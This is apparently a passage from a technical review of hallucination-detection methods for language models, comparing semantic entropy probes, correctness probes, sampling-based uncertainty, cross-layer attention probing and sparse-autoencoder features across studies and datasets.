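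*ReDeEP*, a published method for detecting hallucinations, had a leading score on RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes question answering, summarising and turning data into text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes that score to a spurious correlation. ReDeEP generally performed worse on the individual tasks than on the whole dataset. For Llama-2-7B Chat, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 on question answering down to 0.40 on data-to-text, which is worse than guessing.

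If the captions in the Oxford paper are right, the semantic entropy probe did better than the correctness probe under both protocols, at least for the two 7-billion-parameter models. If the main text is right, no probe was trained on several datasets together, so the study doesn't show whether a correctness probe would still do worse with more varied training data.

The change of dataset is fairly mild under either protocol. All four datasets consist of factual questions in English, and the prompt format is the same across them for a given answer length. Kadavath and colleagues tested a much larger change when they trained their predictor on trivia and evaluated it on Python functions.

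### Other differences between the probes

Differences other than the training target could explain the semantic entropy probe's lead, most obviously the choice of layers. For each probe, Kossen and colleagues reused the layers that had scored best on familiar data. A layer can score well there because it encodes something specific to the training dataset, such as the topic of the question. The correctness probe might therefore have used layers that transfer badly, and might have done better with the semantic entropy probe's layers.

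The layer-by-layer curves largely resolve this worry for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B because they compare the two probes at the same layer. That comparison is especially useful for these models because their two probes in the table had no layers in common. The researchers report that the semantic entropy probe led consistently across layers and datasets. If it led at every layer, its best score was also higher, so no choice of a single layer would put the correctness probe ahead. However, "consistently" may allow a few exceptions, and the curves use one layer at a time, while the table uses five.

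The table also suggests that the choice of layers is not the main cause of the lead, though the four models with short answers are only rough evidence. If layers were the main cause, the lead should be small when the two probes use nearly the same ones. Llama-2-70B's probes share four of five layers, yet its lead is 7.9, slightly larger than the 7.7 for Llama-2-7B, whose probes share none. Phi-3 Mini, whose layers also overlap, has a lead of 9.9, and the other model with no shared layers has a lead of 10.5.

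The doubt is greater for Llama-3-70B, where the two probes' layers are furthest apart. The layer curves do not cover this model.

The filter on mid-range entropies also gave the semantic entropy probe a small advantage on Llama-2-70B's sentence answers. This can't explain the general pattern, because it affects only one row, which has the smallest lead in the table (2.2 points). Without the filter, that lead might have been even smaller.

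Word-overlap grading is a more serious concern because it determines the correctness labels for all the short answers. Random grading mistakes in the test data would shrink a lead rather than create one. For example, if random mistakes account for 5% of the answers marked right and 5% of those marked wrong, every AUROC moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5, and a true lead of ten points is measured as nine.

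Mistakes in the training labels affect only the correctness probe, and they need not be random. Farquhar and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its F1 score exceeded 0.5, so "14 July 1789" fails against the reference "1789", with a score of exactly 0.5. If a dataset's references give only years, a correctness probe trained on it could learn that full dates tend to be "wrong". This would improve its score on held-out questions from the same dataset, which are graded by the same rule, but would be useless or harmful on a dataset whose references give full dates. The probe would then transfer badly because it had learned the grading rule's errors, not because correctness is a poor target.

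The paper's accuracy figures suggest that grading could matter a good deal. On the same datasets, Llama-2-70B's measured accuracy is 9 to 13 percentage points higher with sentence answers than with short ones. On SQuAD, it rises from 31.4% to 43.9%. Some of the gap may be a real improvement, since the prompts differ, and some may come from GPT-4 judging too generously. But some of it probably comes from correct short answers that failed the word-overlap test.

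With sentence-length answers, GPT-4 or GPT-4o did the grading and the semantic entropy probe still led, so poor word-overlap labels can't be the whole explanation. They may explain part of the lead, which for Llama-2-70B is 7.9 points with short answers and only 2.2 with sentences. But the prompt, the number of training examples and the filter also change between the two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* also suggests that grading may matter. It uses a language model to judge correctness for its labels, and its correctness probe beat its semantic entropy probe on MedicalQA. But that test used familiar data, and the paper does not compare the two ways of grading.

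Another limitation is that the researchers fitted both probes with the default penalty on large weights in scikit-learn, a standard software library. A stronger penalty can stop a classifier from using weak cues that happen to work in one dataset. If correctness probes rely on such cues more than semantic entropy probes do, tuning the penalty might have helped them more.

### Is entropy easier to learn?

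Kossen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the lead. One is that entropy is internal to the model and therefore easier to predict from hidden states, as the probes' scores on their own targets suggest.

Ease of prediction is useful only if entropy also tracks errors, and a simple formula shows how the two combine. Let $A$ be the probe's AUROC for telling high entropy from low. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers with high entropy, and $b$ the share of right answers with high entropy. If the probe's scores carry no further information about correctness within the high group or within the low group, its AUROC for detecting errors is

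$$0.5 + (a-b)(A-0.5)$$

Suppose a semantic entropy probe has $A = 0.9$ for predicting high entropy, and 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right answers have high entropy. Its AUROC for errors is then $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.74$. A correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would detect errors slightly better, even though its score is 15 points lower than the semantic entropy probe's score on entropy. Real semantic entropy probes may detect errors a little better than the formula implies, because answers with very high entropy are probably wrong more often than those just above the threshold.

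The results on familiar data are much like this example. Entropy was clearly easier to predict than correctness, yet the two probes detected errors about equally well. The researchers measured this difference in ease of prediction on familiar data, where semantic entropy had no reliable advantage, so the difference can't by itself explain why semantic entropy leads only when the dataset changes.

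A better version of the explanation is that a semantic entropy probe will transfer if the hidden states signal entropy in the same way on every dataset, which keeps $A$ high, and if entropy keeps tracking errors, which keeps $a-b$ large. There is good evidence for the second condition, at least on questions like these, because sampled semantic entropy detects errors on many datasets without training on any of them. The evidence for the first is indirect, because the paper compares the probes on their own targets only on familiar data. The most direct test would be to train a probe on one dataset, such as TriviaQA, and measure how well it predicts entropy on another, such as BioASQ. The passage test with Llama-2-7B shows that a probe's predictions can respond sensibly to a kind of prompt it never trained on, but the questions in that test also came from TriviaQA.

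An entropy label also summarises ten sampled answers, while a correctness label records only whether one answer is right. If the model gets a question right by luck, the correctness probe is trained on it as a success, although more samples would show the model's uncertainty. Some of the entropy probe's lead could therefore come from using more samples per training question rather than from measuring entropy.

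The Oxford comparison does not include a correctness probe trained on the share of sampled answers that are right. Such a probe would separate these possibilities. If it transferred as well as the semantic entropy probe, the advantage would come from sampling. If it transferred less well, the case for entropy as a target would be stronger. Kadavath and colleagues used this kind of label, though not for a probe.

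### Do correctness probes learn the dataset?

The researchers' other explanation is that correctness probes learn cues that work only on the training data, such as whether a question is on a subject where the model is unusually accurate or inaccurate. Suppose a model is bad at questions about sport, and the training dataset contains many of them. A correctness probe can lower its training error by learning to recognise sport. This doesn't help on a biomedical dataset, where the weights used to recognise sport may respond to unrelated features of the text and add noise to the risk score. On this view, a semantic entropy probe is more likely to detect something that arises on any subject, such as the model failing to retrieve the facts it needs.

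This explains the shift between familiar and unseen data better than ease of prediction does, because such cues would produce a tie on familiar data and a deficit on unseen data. The RAGTruth result also shows that detectors based on a model's internal values can exploit differences between tasks.

But semantic entropy probes can learn such cues too. If the model is bad at sport, its answers about sport will probably vary, so recognising sport would also help to predict entropy. A probe that relies on the yes-no format of many BioASQ questions should have trouble on TriviaQA, which has few yes-no questions. So the explanation needs a reason why semantic entropy probes would depend less on such cues.

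Entropy probes may rely less on features specific to the training data because entropy is internal to the model. If the hidden state contains a strong and general signal of uncertainty, a probe trained on entropy can fit most of its labels with that signal and gains less from using other features. The signal matches correctness labels less well because of confident errors, lucky guesses and grading mistakes. A correctness probe with thousands of inputs will therefore use whatever else reduces its training error, including the subject of the question and the style of the answer. In this account, both explanations are partly right. The account is plausible, but Kossen and colleagues did not examine which features either probe uses and leave that to future research.

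Some of the lead may also come from BioASQ's mix of yes-no and open questions. A model has at least an even chance of answering many yes-no questions correctly, so it probably gets more of them right than open ones. A semantic entropy probe trained on the other datasets may have learned to give low risk scores when a question has few plausible answers. It would then do well on BioASQ by separating yes-no questions from open ones, without detecting whether the model knew the biomedical facts. This would be consistent with the large gap on BioASQ, but confirming it would require scoring the two kinds of question separately.

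### The distance to sampling

Semantic entropy probes are meant to replace sampling, so the study also compares them with three methods that generate ten extra answers to every test question. These include sampled semantic entropy and naive entropy. Naive entropy also measures variation among the samples but doesn't group answers that have the same meaning.

In the third method, p(True), the model judges its own answer. The prompt shows the question, ten "brainstormed" answers and the greedy answer, then asks whether the greedy answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Before the question, the prompt includes ten worked examples in the same format, each with the correct verdict. The full prompt therefore contains 121 answers, eleven for each of eleven questions. The method also requires correctness labels, but only ten, one for each worked example.

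Sampled semantic entropy and naive entropy need no training, so changing the dataset does not hurt them. p(True) uses worked examples from a dataset, but the researchers found that the choice of dataset usually did not affect its performance. These three methods therefore score the same or nearly the same in both settings, while a probe can get worse when the questions change.

On unseen datasets with short answers, semantic entropy probes approached the sampling methods but did not match them. With sentence answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, neither kind of probe matched the sampling methods on familiar or unseen datasets. For short answers on familiar data, the paper charts the sampling methods next to the probes, but its text compares only the two kinds of probe.

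The paper shows these comparisons only in bar charts, without exact figures for the remaining gap. In the earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues, sampled semantic entropy scored about ten points higher than a correctness probe on average, which gives a rough sense of scale. But that study used a different probe and some different models, so subtracting the leads in the table above from ten points would not give a meaningful estimate of the gap.

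Other papers' scores for "semantic entropy probes" can't always fill in the missing numbers either. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a method with that name but trains it on labels for whether each answer is a hallucination. The method is therefore a correctness probe, and its results don't show how well entropy works as a training target.

Some gap is to be expected, because the probe predicts from one forward pass what sampling measures directly, and it was trained on one or two thousand examples. Its training labels are also just high or low, so they omit finer differences that sampling can measure.

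### Paying for ten more answers

The argument for accepting a probe's lower accuracy is that sampling takes much more computation. A service that answers a million questions a day would have to generate ten million extra answers, then compare them for meaning. Generating the samples in parallel can limit the delay for users but does not reduce the total computation. A probe on five layers of Llama-2-7B needs 20,480 multiplications per question, whereas the model needs about seven billion for every token it generates.

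Ten samples may be more than necessary. Farquhar and colleagues advise that more samples are better but that about five are plenty. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* presents a Bayesian method of estimating semantic entropy that gives more samples to harder questions. The method matched the performance of Farquhar and colleagues' approach with only 53% of the samples. Using fewer samples makes sampling more competitive with probes, but generating even five extra answers takes far more compute than running one probe.

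Semantic entropy probes still require sampling to produce their training labels. Labelling 2,000 training questions takes as many extra answers as sampling at test time would for the first 2,000 user questions, and after that the probe uses fewer in total. The same reasoning could justify a much larger training set. Labelling 100,000 questions would take a million extra answers, which the million-question service above would generate in under two and a half hours if it sampled at test time.

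Kossen and colleagues propose narrowing the gap this way, using unlabelled data. They also expect larger training sets to make more complex probes practical, which could pick up information that a weighted sum of the hidden state misses. The training questions could cover many more subjects than the four datasets do, and this variety might improve transfer more than simply adding more questions.

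More data could bring the probe close to sampling, but there is no reason to expect training on entropy alone to make it much better than sampling. The proposal also includes ordinary text from a model's training data, which would be harder to use than questions. Prose can continue in many reasonable ways, so varied continuations would often reflect that openness rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

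## Confident errors and several answers to one question

The questions in the Oxford datasets are mostly about facts that a model either knows or has to guess, and guesses tend to vary. Semantic entropy is less useful for questions where a model may repeat a common misconception in every sample. It is also less useful when an application has to choose between several answers to the same question, because it gives the question only one value. Two later papers cover these situations, and both report that correctness probes do better than probes trained on semantic entropy. It is harder to establish how much of the difference comes from the training target.

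### A ceiling set by confident errors

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. The samples vary for 25 of the wrong answers, and the other 15 are confident errors. Suppose also, as the best case for semantic entropy, that the samples agree for all 60 right answers, so there are no false alarms. A probe that perfectly reproduces the high and low entropy labels then catches 25 errors and misses 15.

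There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The probe orders 25 × 60 = 1,500 of them correctly and ties on the remaining 900, so its AUROC is

$$\frac{1500 + 0.5\times 900}{2400} \approx 0.81$$

More generally, if right answers never vary and a share $c$ of the errors are confident, the AUROC is $1-c/2$, which is 0.75 when half the errors are confident and 0.55 when nine in ten are. Finer entropy labels would not help, because the varied errors already rank above every right answer and the confident errors have the same entropy as the right answers.

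Even with an AUROC of 0.81, catching the last errors requires flagging many right answers. Suppose a user needs to catch 36 of the 40 errors. After flagging the 25 varied errors, the user still needs 11 more from the 75 low-entropy answers, only 15 of which are wrong. The labels don't distinguish between these answers, so the user would have to flag about 55 at random, including 44 right ones. In total, the user would flag 80 of the 100 answers, and more than half of those would be right.

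A probe trained on entropy could in principle exceed this ceiling if the features it uses to predict entropy also happened to differ between confident errors and right answers. But of the two targets, only correctness favors such features during training, and even then the probe may not learn them. The better target therefore depends partly on how many of a model's errors are confident, which varies with the questions.

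### Correctness probes on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit false beliefs, so it should produce many confident errors. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on it for 11 models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion). They mainly study how few dimensions of the hidden state a probe needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also compare their probes with semantic entropy.

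The dataset has a right and a wrong answer to each question. The researchers give the model the question followed by one of these answers and record the hidden state at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is right. They put both answers to a question in the same set, training or test, so the probe can't benefit from having seen a test question in training.

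These probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, with the three GPT-2 models at the bottom of the range. For four models, the paper also gives scores for other methods:

| Model | Sampled semantic entropy | P(True) | CCS | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

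P(True) uses the model to classify an answer as correct or incorrect. The version here is simpler than the Oxford study's because its prompt includes no sampled answers or worked examples. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a probe trained on contrasting pairs of statements without labels for which are true.

Sampled semantic entropy did little better than chance on all four models. Cho and colleagues attribute this to confident misconceptions, which is a reasonable but limited explanation. Under the assumptions of the formula above, an AUROC of 0.58 would mean that about 84% of the errors were confident, which is believable for questions chosen to mislead. But the formula applies to a model's own answers, and the probes in this study judge answers from the dataset.

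### One label for two answers

The paper's most direct evidence on the training target is a short appendix note. It reports that probes trained on semantic entropy "failed" to separate right from wrong answers, while probes trained on correctness succeeded. The note gives no AUROC for the failed probes and doesn't explain how the researchers assigned the entropy labels.

Semantic entropy describes the answers a model gives to a question, so it is natural to compute it once per question. In this dataset, the right answer and the wrong answer to a question would then get the same label.

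A small example shows the consequence. Suppose the model's samples all agree on question A, which has an entropy of 0, and vary on question B, which has an entropy of 0.9. Each question comes with one right and one wrong answer, and each answer gets its question's entropy as its risk score. There are four wrong-right pairs:

- The wrong and right answers to A tie, and so do the wrong and right answers to B.
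- The wrong answer to B scores higher than the right answer to A, which is the correct order.
- The wrong answer to A scores lower than the right answer to B, which is the incorrect order.

The AUROC is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Adding more questions doesn't change this, because the wrong answers always have the same set of scores as the right ones. The result would be 0.5 even if the model never made a confident error. A probe reading the end of each answer could give the two answers different scores, since their hidden states differ, but its training would push it toward giving them the same score.

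If the researchers assigned the labels this way, the failure results from the design, not from misconceptions. It would also be weak evidence about the Oxford probes, which score one answer per question, written by the model itself.

However, another part of the appendix suggests that the answers in each pair did not always share one entropy value. It reports an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. If each pair shared one value, the two averages would be equal and the AUROC would be 0.5.

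The unequal averages could have arisen in at least two ways. The researchers may have put each supplied answer in the prompt and sampled what the model wrote next. In that case the entropy measures how varied the continuations are, not uncertainty about the answer. Or they may have sampled answers to the question alone and sorted the questions by whether the model's own answer was right. That would be a proper test of semantic entropy, but comparing its 0.58 with a probe's 0.94 on supplied answers would then be misleading. It would also be unclear how the entropy-trained probes got their labels.

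The entropy values are strikingly low in any case. With five samples, the smallest possible disagreement is a split of four to one, which has an entropy of 0.50. If the researchers counted samples, an average of 0.060 means that at most 12% of the sets of five contained any disagreement at all. For wrong answers, the limit is 23%. (The reported standard deviations, 0.089 and 0.142, are too small for values that are all either 0 or at least 0.50. The researchers may have averaged several runs or weighted the groups by probability.)

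Some of this agreement comes from the sampling settings. Cho and colleagues drew five samples at a temperature of 0.7, while the Oxford study drew ten at a temperature of 1. An alternative answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 59% chance of being absent from five samples and a 35% chance of being absent from ten. The lower temperature also makes such answers rarer. A probe trained on these entropies would have few high-entropy examples to learn from, and this alone might have made it fail.

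The appendix gives a good argument that entropy is a poor target for misconceptions, but little experimental evidence. The table also shows that CCS, which learns without correctness labels, reaches 0.85 on Mistral-7B and 0.80 on Qwen2-7B. For these two models, much of the gap between semantic entropy and the correctness probe may therefore come from judging each answer separately, and less from having correctness labels.

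### Supplied answers and the model's own

A deployed probe has to classify answers the model wrote itself, which is harder than classifying supplied answers. Many supplied wrong answers are ones the model would never have given, and its hidden states may reflect their low probability under the model. When the model writes a wrong answer itself, it has already ranked that answer above the alternatives.

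Cho and colleagues tried to measure the difference by generating answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions with Qwen2-7B. They graded the answers by keyword overlap and by asking Qwen2-7B, but the two grades agreed so rarely that they did not report an AUROC. They avoided the grading problem by using CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset where the model's answer is a single letter. There, a detector based on the same hidden states scored 0.957 on 242 supplied answers and 0.688 on 199 of the model's own.

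The samples are small, but a drop of 27 points is too large to be mostly noise. If the TruthfulQA probes dropped as much, they would lose most of their lead over sampled semantic entropy. The score of 0.688 is also close to the 0.687 average that Farquhar and colleagues found for a correctness probe on models' own answers. The paper presents its high scores as evidence of where hidden states encode correctness, not as a forecast of how well a deployed detector would work.

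Wording may also raise the scores on supplied answers. For example, the right answers in TruthfulQA might deny a question's premise more often than the wrong ones, and a probe could learn to recognise denials. The researchers found that answer length barely predicts correctness, with an AUROC of 0.54. They also tested the probe on rephrased answers and got 0.926, but the rephrasing only added openings such as "To be precise", so any clue in the original wording remained.

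GPT-2's results suggest that such clues exist. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 that stores few facts. When the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to each dataset separately, it scored 0.63 on science questions from SciQ, 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and 0.77 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to be deceptive. It seems unlikely that GPT-2 stores more information about misconceptions than about school science. The paper does not include a classifier given only the text of the answers, which would show how well wording alone predicts correctness.

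### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

The advantage of reading hidden states largely disappears on ordinary questions, at least in comparison with P(True). For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues compared P(True) with a detector that measures whether a hidden state is closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones. This detector performs about as well as a trained probe. They used 500 examples from each of four datasets:

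| Dataset | P(True) | Hidden-state detector |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On the three ordinary datasets, the two methods are within about three points of each other. The model's own verdict, P(True), is slightly worse than chance on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues therefore write that the internal advantage "is confined to one regime". But P(True) seems sensitive to set-up details, since the same model scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA in the comparison of four models.

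This near-tie does not extend to semantic entropy, which the researchers did not test on the ordinary datasets. P(True) is computed for each answer, so it can be higher for the right answer in a pair. Semantic entropy computed once per question is the same for both answers, so it would score 0.5 on all of these datasets, however easy the questions were. The Oxford results are better evidence for models' own answers to ordinary questions, and sampling did at least as well as correctness probes in most of those comparisons.

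The practical conclusion is narrower than the paper's headline numbers suggest. A developer who expects many misconceptions should not rely on entropy, whether sampled or predicted by a probe. It is less certain whether a correctness probe would catch a model's own confident errors, because none of these TruthfulQA scores measures that.

### Attention across layers

In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) test probes on the models' own answers. Their method, CLAP, is a correctness probe that reads every layer of the language model at once. They reasoned that the most useful layer probably differs between tasks, so a probe fixed to one layer will often miss useful information.

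CLAP takes each layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer. Llama-7B, for example, has 32 of these, each with 4,096 numbers. A learned projection reduces each one to 128 numbers, and the probe arranges the results in layer order. It then adds a learned vector at the start and passes the sequence through a transformer with one or two layers.

The transformer's attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. The weights depend on the vectors, so the probe can draw on different layers for different answers. The extra vector at the start collects the result, and a linear classifier turns it into a probability that the answer is wrong. For Llama-7B, the larger version of CLAP has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a logistic regression on one layer. It still takes little compute, about 40 million operations per answer according to Suresh and colleagues.

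The researchers tested five models with two to eight billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (the source of the Oxford study's NQ Open) and StrategyQA, a set of yes-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They labelled short answers by word overlap and StrategyQA answers by the final yes or no.

On data similar to their training data, CLAP's AUROC was only 0.1 to 2.5 points higher than that of a logistic regression on the last layer, averaged over the three datasets, when both were trained on greedy answers. For Llama-7B, concatenating the compressed hidden states without attention did as well as CLAP on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Attention may help a little on unseen data, but the differences there were about as large as the variation between training runs.

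### Separating the target from the architecture

Suresh and colleagues compare CLAP with semantic entropy probes only on unseen datasets. They say that CLAP outperforms other detection strategies on familiar data, but those results do not include semantic entropy probes. For the unseen data, they used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three question sets built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The Wikidata sets cover the countries of cities, the birth dates of players and the casts of films. Training on each of the five datasets and testing on each of the others gives twenty combinations.

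The paper reports relative improvements, so a rise in AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66 would count as 10%. The first two columns below show the paper's averages. The second uses the single-layer correctness probe that did best on held-out data from the training dataset. The third divides one improvement by the other to estimate how far an ordinary correctness probe was ahead of a semantic entropy probe. This estimate is approximate because it uses averages.

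| Model | CLAP over semantic entropy probe | CLAP over single-layer correctness probe | Single-layer correctness probe over semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 45.2% | 2.1% | 42% |
| Alpaca-7B | 18.0% | 1.4% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 35.6% | 1.3% | 34% |
| Gemma-2B | 25.1% | 3.6% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1% | −1.6% | 17% |

CLAP's architecture explains very little of its lead over semantic entropy probes. A plain correctness probe on one layer leads them by nearly as much, and by slightly more for Llama-3.1-8B. This is the reverse of the Oxford result, where semantic entropy probes led on unseen datasets for every model.

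But the size of the gap is suspicious. A semantic entropy probe at chance would have an AUROC of 0.5, so CLAP would need about 0.73 to be 45% better on Llama-7B. The paper gives CLAP's scores for only two of Llama-7B's twenty combinations, 0.57 and 0.56. Either CLAP did much better on most of the others, or the semantic entropy probes were often worse than chance. Scores below chance would suggest that the labels or the datasets put these probes at a disadvantage.

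The film questions are one possible cause. A film has many cast members, so a model that knows the film well could name a different actor in each sample and be right every time. If the prompts ask for any one actor, semantic entropy would be high for exactly the films the model knows best. Training on those questions could teach a probe to associate knowledge of a film with hallucination, and testing on them would penalise a probe that had learned to detect hallucination correctly. Eight of the twenty combinations involve film casts.

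Noisy sampling is another possible explanation. On TriviaQA, 43% of Llama-7B's greedy answers were wrong, but 77% of its answers sampled at a temperature of 1 were. Many questions that the model answered correctly must therefore have had mostly wrong samples, and would get a high entropy label. In the published workshop version, Suresh and colleagues also test SelfCheck, which checks whether an answer is consistent with other samples. It scored only 0.54 to 0.60 on average, so agreement between samples seems to have been a weak sign of correctness in this set-up. Noise can't be the full explanation, though, because Vicuna-7B's two error rates were much closer, at 85% and 94%, and its semantic entropy probe still did badly.

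The paper does not describe how the researchers trained the semantic entropy probes, including how many samples they used, where they set the threshold or which layer they read, so the large gap can't be credited to the training target alone. The researchers did not train CLAP itself on entropy labels, which would have changed the target while keeping the architecture fixed.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

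A more basic limitation of semantic entropy is that it can't help a system choose the best of several answers to one question. Suppose a model gives ten answers, four right and six wrong. Sampled semantic entropy assigns the same score to all ten, so all 24 wrong-right pairs tie and the AUROC within the question is 0.5. A probe at the last token of the question has the same problem, because it runs before the answers exist. A probe at the end of each answer can give different scores, but it can't learn from entropy labels which answer should score higher.

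Different answers to the same question can have different correctness labels, so Suresh and colleagues sampled eight or ten extra answers to every training question and labelled each one separately. They then tested the probes on sampled answers to new questions. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the datasets. The single-layer probe is a logistic regression on the last layer.

| Model | Single layer, greedy answers only | Single layer, sampled answers added | CLAP, greedy answers only | CLAP, sampled answers added |
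|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.758 | 0.888 | 0.743 | 0.899 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.881 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.908 | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.654 | 0.734 | 0.697 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.683 | 0.735 | 0.696 | 0.749 |

Adding sampled answers to the training data improved the single-layer probe by 1 to 13 points. When both probes were trained with the extra data, CLAP outperformed the single-layer probe by only 0.2 to 3 points. For most of the models, the additional labels helped much more than the change in architecture.

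Part of the benefit depended on putting all the answers to a question in the same training batch, the group of examples that a probe processes before each update. With random batches, the single-layer probe for Llama-7B scored 0.775 instead of 0.888. A logistic regression trained to completion should reach the same solution regardless of the order of its examples, so a gap this large suggests that some of the probes had not finished learning. Small differences between the columns of the table are therefore hard to interpret.

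These scores are also weaker evidence than they appear that a probe can choose between answers to the same question. They pool the answers to all the test questions, so nearly every pair of one wrong and one right answer comes from two different questions. For Llama-7B on TriviaQA, the test set has 1,800 questions with ten sampled answers each. Of the roughly 58 million wrong-right pairs, at most 45,000, fewer than one in a thousand, come from the same question. A probe that only recognised hard questions could get a high score without being able to pick the best of ten answers. The paper does not report a score for pairs within the same question.

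Its experiment on second attempts is more informative. CLAP first checks the model's greedy answer. If CLAP flags it, the system generates a second answer and CLAP checks that too. The system declines to answer if CLAP flags both. A score that depends only on the question would be useless for this, because it would reject the second answer whenever it rejected the first.

Suresh and colleagues ran this test with three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. When the system declined to answer after one flag, it answered about 48 of every 100 questions and got about 33 right. A second attempt by random sampling raised these numbers to about 62 and 39. When the second attempt used DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the model's later layers with its earlier ones to favour factual answers, the system answered 73 and got about 48 right.

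CLAP can therefore do something useful that a question-level score can't, although fewer than half of the additional answers from random sampling were right. The task is also easier on StrategyQA than in general, because its questions are yes-no and a probe that correctly rejects one answer has identified the right one.

A target based on agreement could also distinguish between answers if it labelled each one with the share of other samples that have the same meaning. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, Canberra would get the lowest risk because it was the most common answer. Like semantic entropy labels, these labels would need no reference answers. A probe could learn them from the end of each answer, but they would still mark a confident error as safe.

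## Whether hidden states encode uncertainty and correctness separately

Kossen and colleagues offered two explanations for why semantic entropy probes transfer better than correctness probes. The first is that entropy is internal to the model and so easier to read from its hidden states. The second is that correctness probes learn cues that work only on their training data. Both are claims about what hidden states contain, and probe scores are only indirect evidence for them. Some later studies examine hidden states more directly by splitting them into parts, changing some of the parts, or comparing the directions that separate right answers from wrong ones.

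### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has one clear meaning, because a model represents more concepts than the hidden state has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the hidden state $x$ as a much longer list of features $z$, then rebuilds the hidden state from the list:

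$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$, rewarding an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ and penalising the use of many features at once, so each hidden state becomes a sum of a few feature directions. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

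Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, applied published sparse autoencoders to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Llama has one autoencoder for each of its 32 layers, and each autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, giving about a million features to search.

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the model's top choice was right and how evenly it spread its probability over the four options. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the middle half. Then they looked for features that were significantly more active on one side of two comparisons:

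- Uncertain right answers against confident right answers, which holds correctness fixed.
- Confident wrong answers against confident right answers, which holds confidence roughly fixed.

Features that passed only the first test are "pure uncertainty" features, those that passed only the second are "pure incorrectness" features, and those that passed both are "confounded". Llama had 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded features, while Gemma had 7,766, 3,778 and 934, respectively.

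"Pure" means only that a feature was not statistically significant in the other comparison, which is weak evidence that it is unrelated to the other property. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, 90% of Llama's confounded features kept their label, but only 7.5% of its pure incorrectness features did. Most of the pure incorrectness features that lost their label turned out to track uncertainty too.

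Chance could also account for many of the pure incorrectness features, because the researchers used a 5% significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests. Even if only 1% of Llama's million features were active often enough to test, about 260 would pass a two-sided test in the required direction by chance in each comparison, which is close to the 255 pure incorrectness features reported.

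### Switching features off

Patel and colleagues tested what the features do by setting them to zero while the model answered. They encoded the hidden state at the last token with the autoencoder, zeroed the chosen features, and added only the change this made to the decoder's output back to the original hidden state. This keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The researchers used half of MMLU's 14,042 test questions to find and screen features, and the other half to measure the effect of removing many features at once. The table gives Llama's results on the second half. The last two rows differ only in how the researchers screened the 102 confounded features, each of which they first tested alone.

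| Features removed | Number | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.9% | 0.824 |
| Random active features, screened the same way as the next row | 55 | 62.0% | 0.818 |
| Confounded, if removal lowered entropy without hurting accuracy | 55 | 63.0% | 0.205 |
| Confounded, if removal lowered entropy | 86 | 51.1% | 0.221 |

The last two rows are the study's best evidence that uncertainty and correctness can change independently. Both interventions cut entropy by about three-quarters, but one raised accuracy by about a point and the other lowered it by almost eleven. A drop in entropy is therefore weak evidence that the answers improved.

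Patel and colleagues describe the confounded features as detrimental because removing the right ones improves accuracy. But the gain is only 77 questions out of about 7,000 for Llama and 14 for Gemma, whose accuracy rose from 67.65% to 67.85%. The fall in entropy also has a drawback. If the entropy is in nats, a value of 0.205 corresponds to giving one option a probability of about 96% and splitting the rest evenly. Llama was right 63% of the time, so the intervention mostly made it overconfident.

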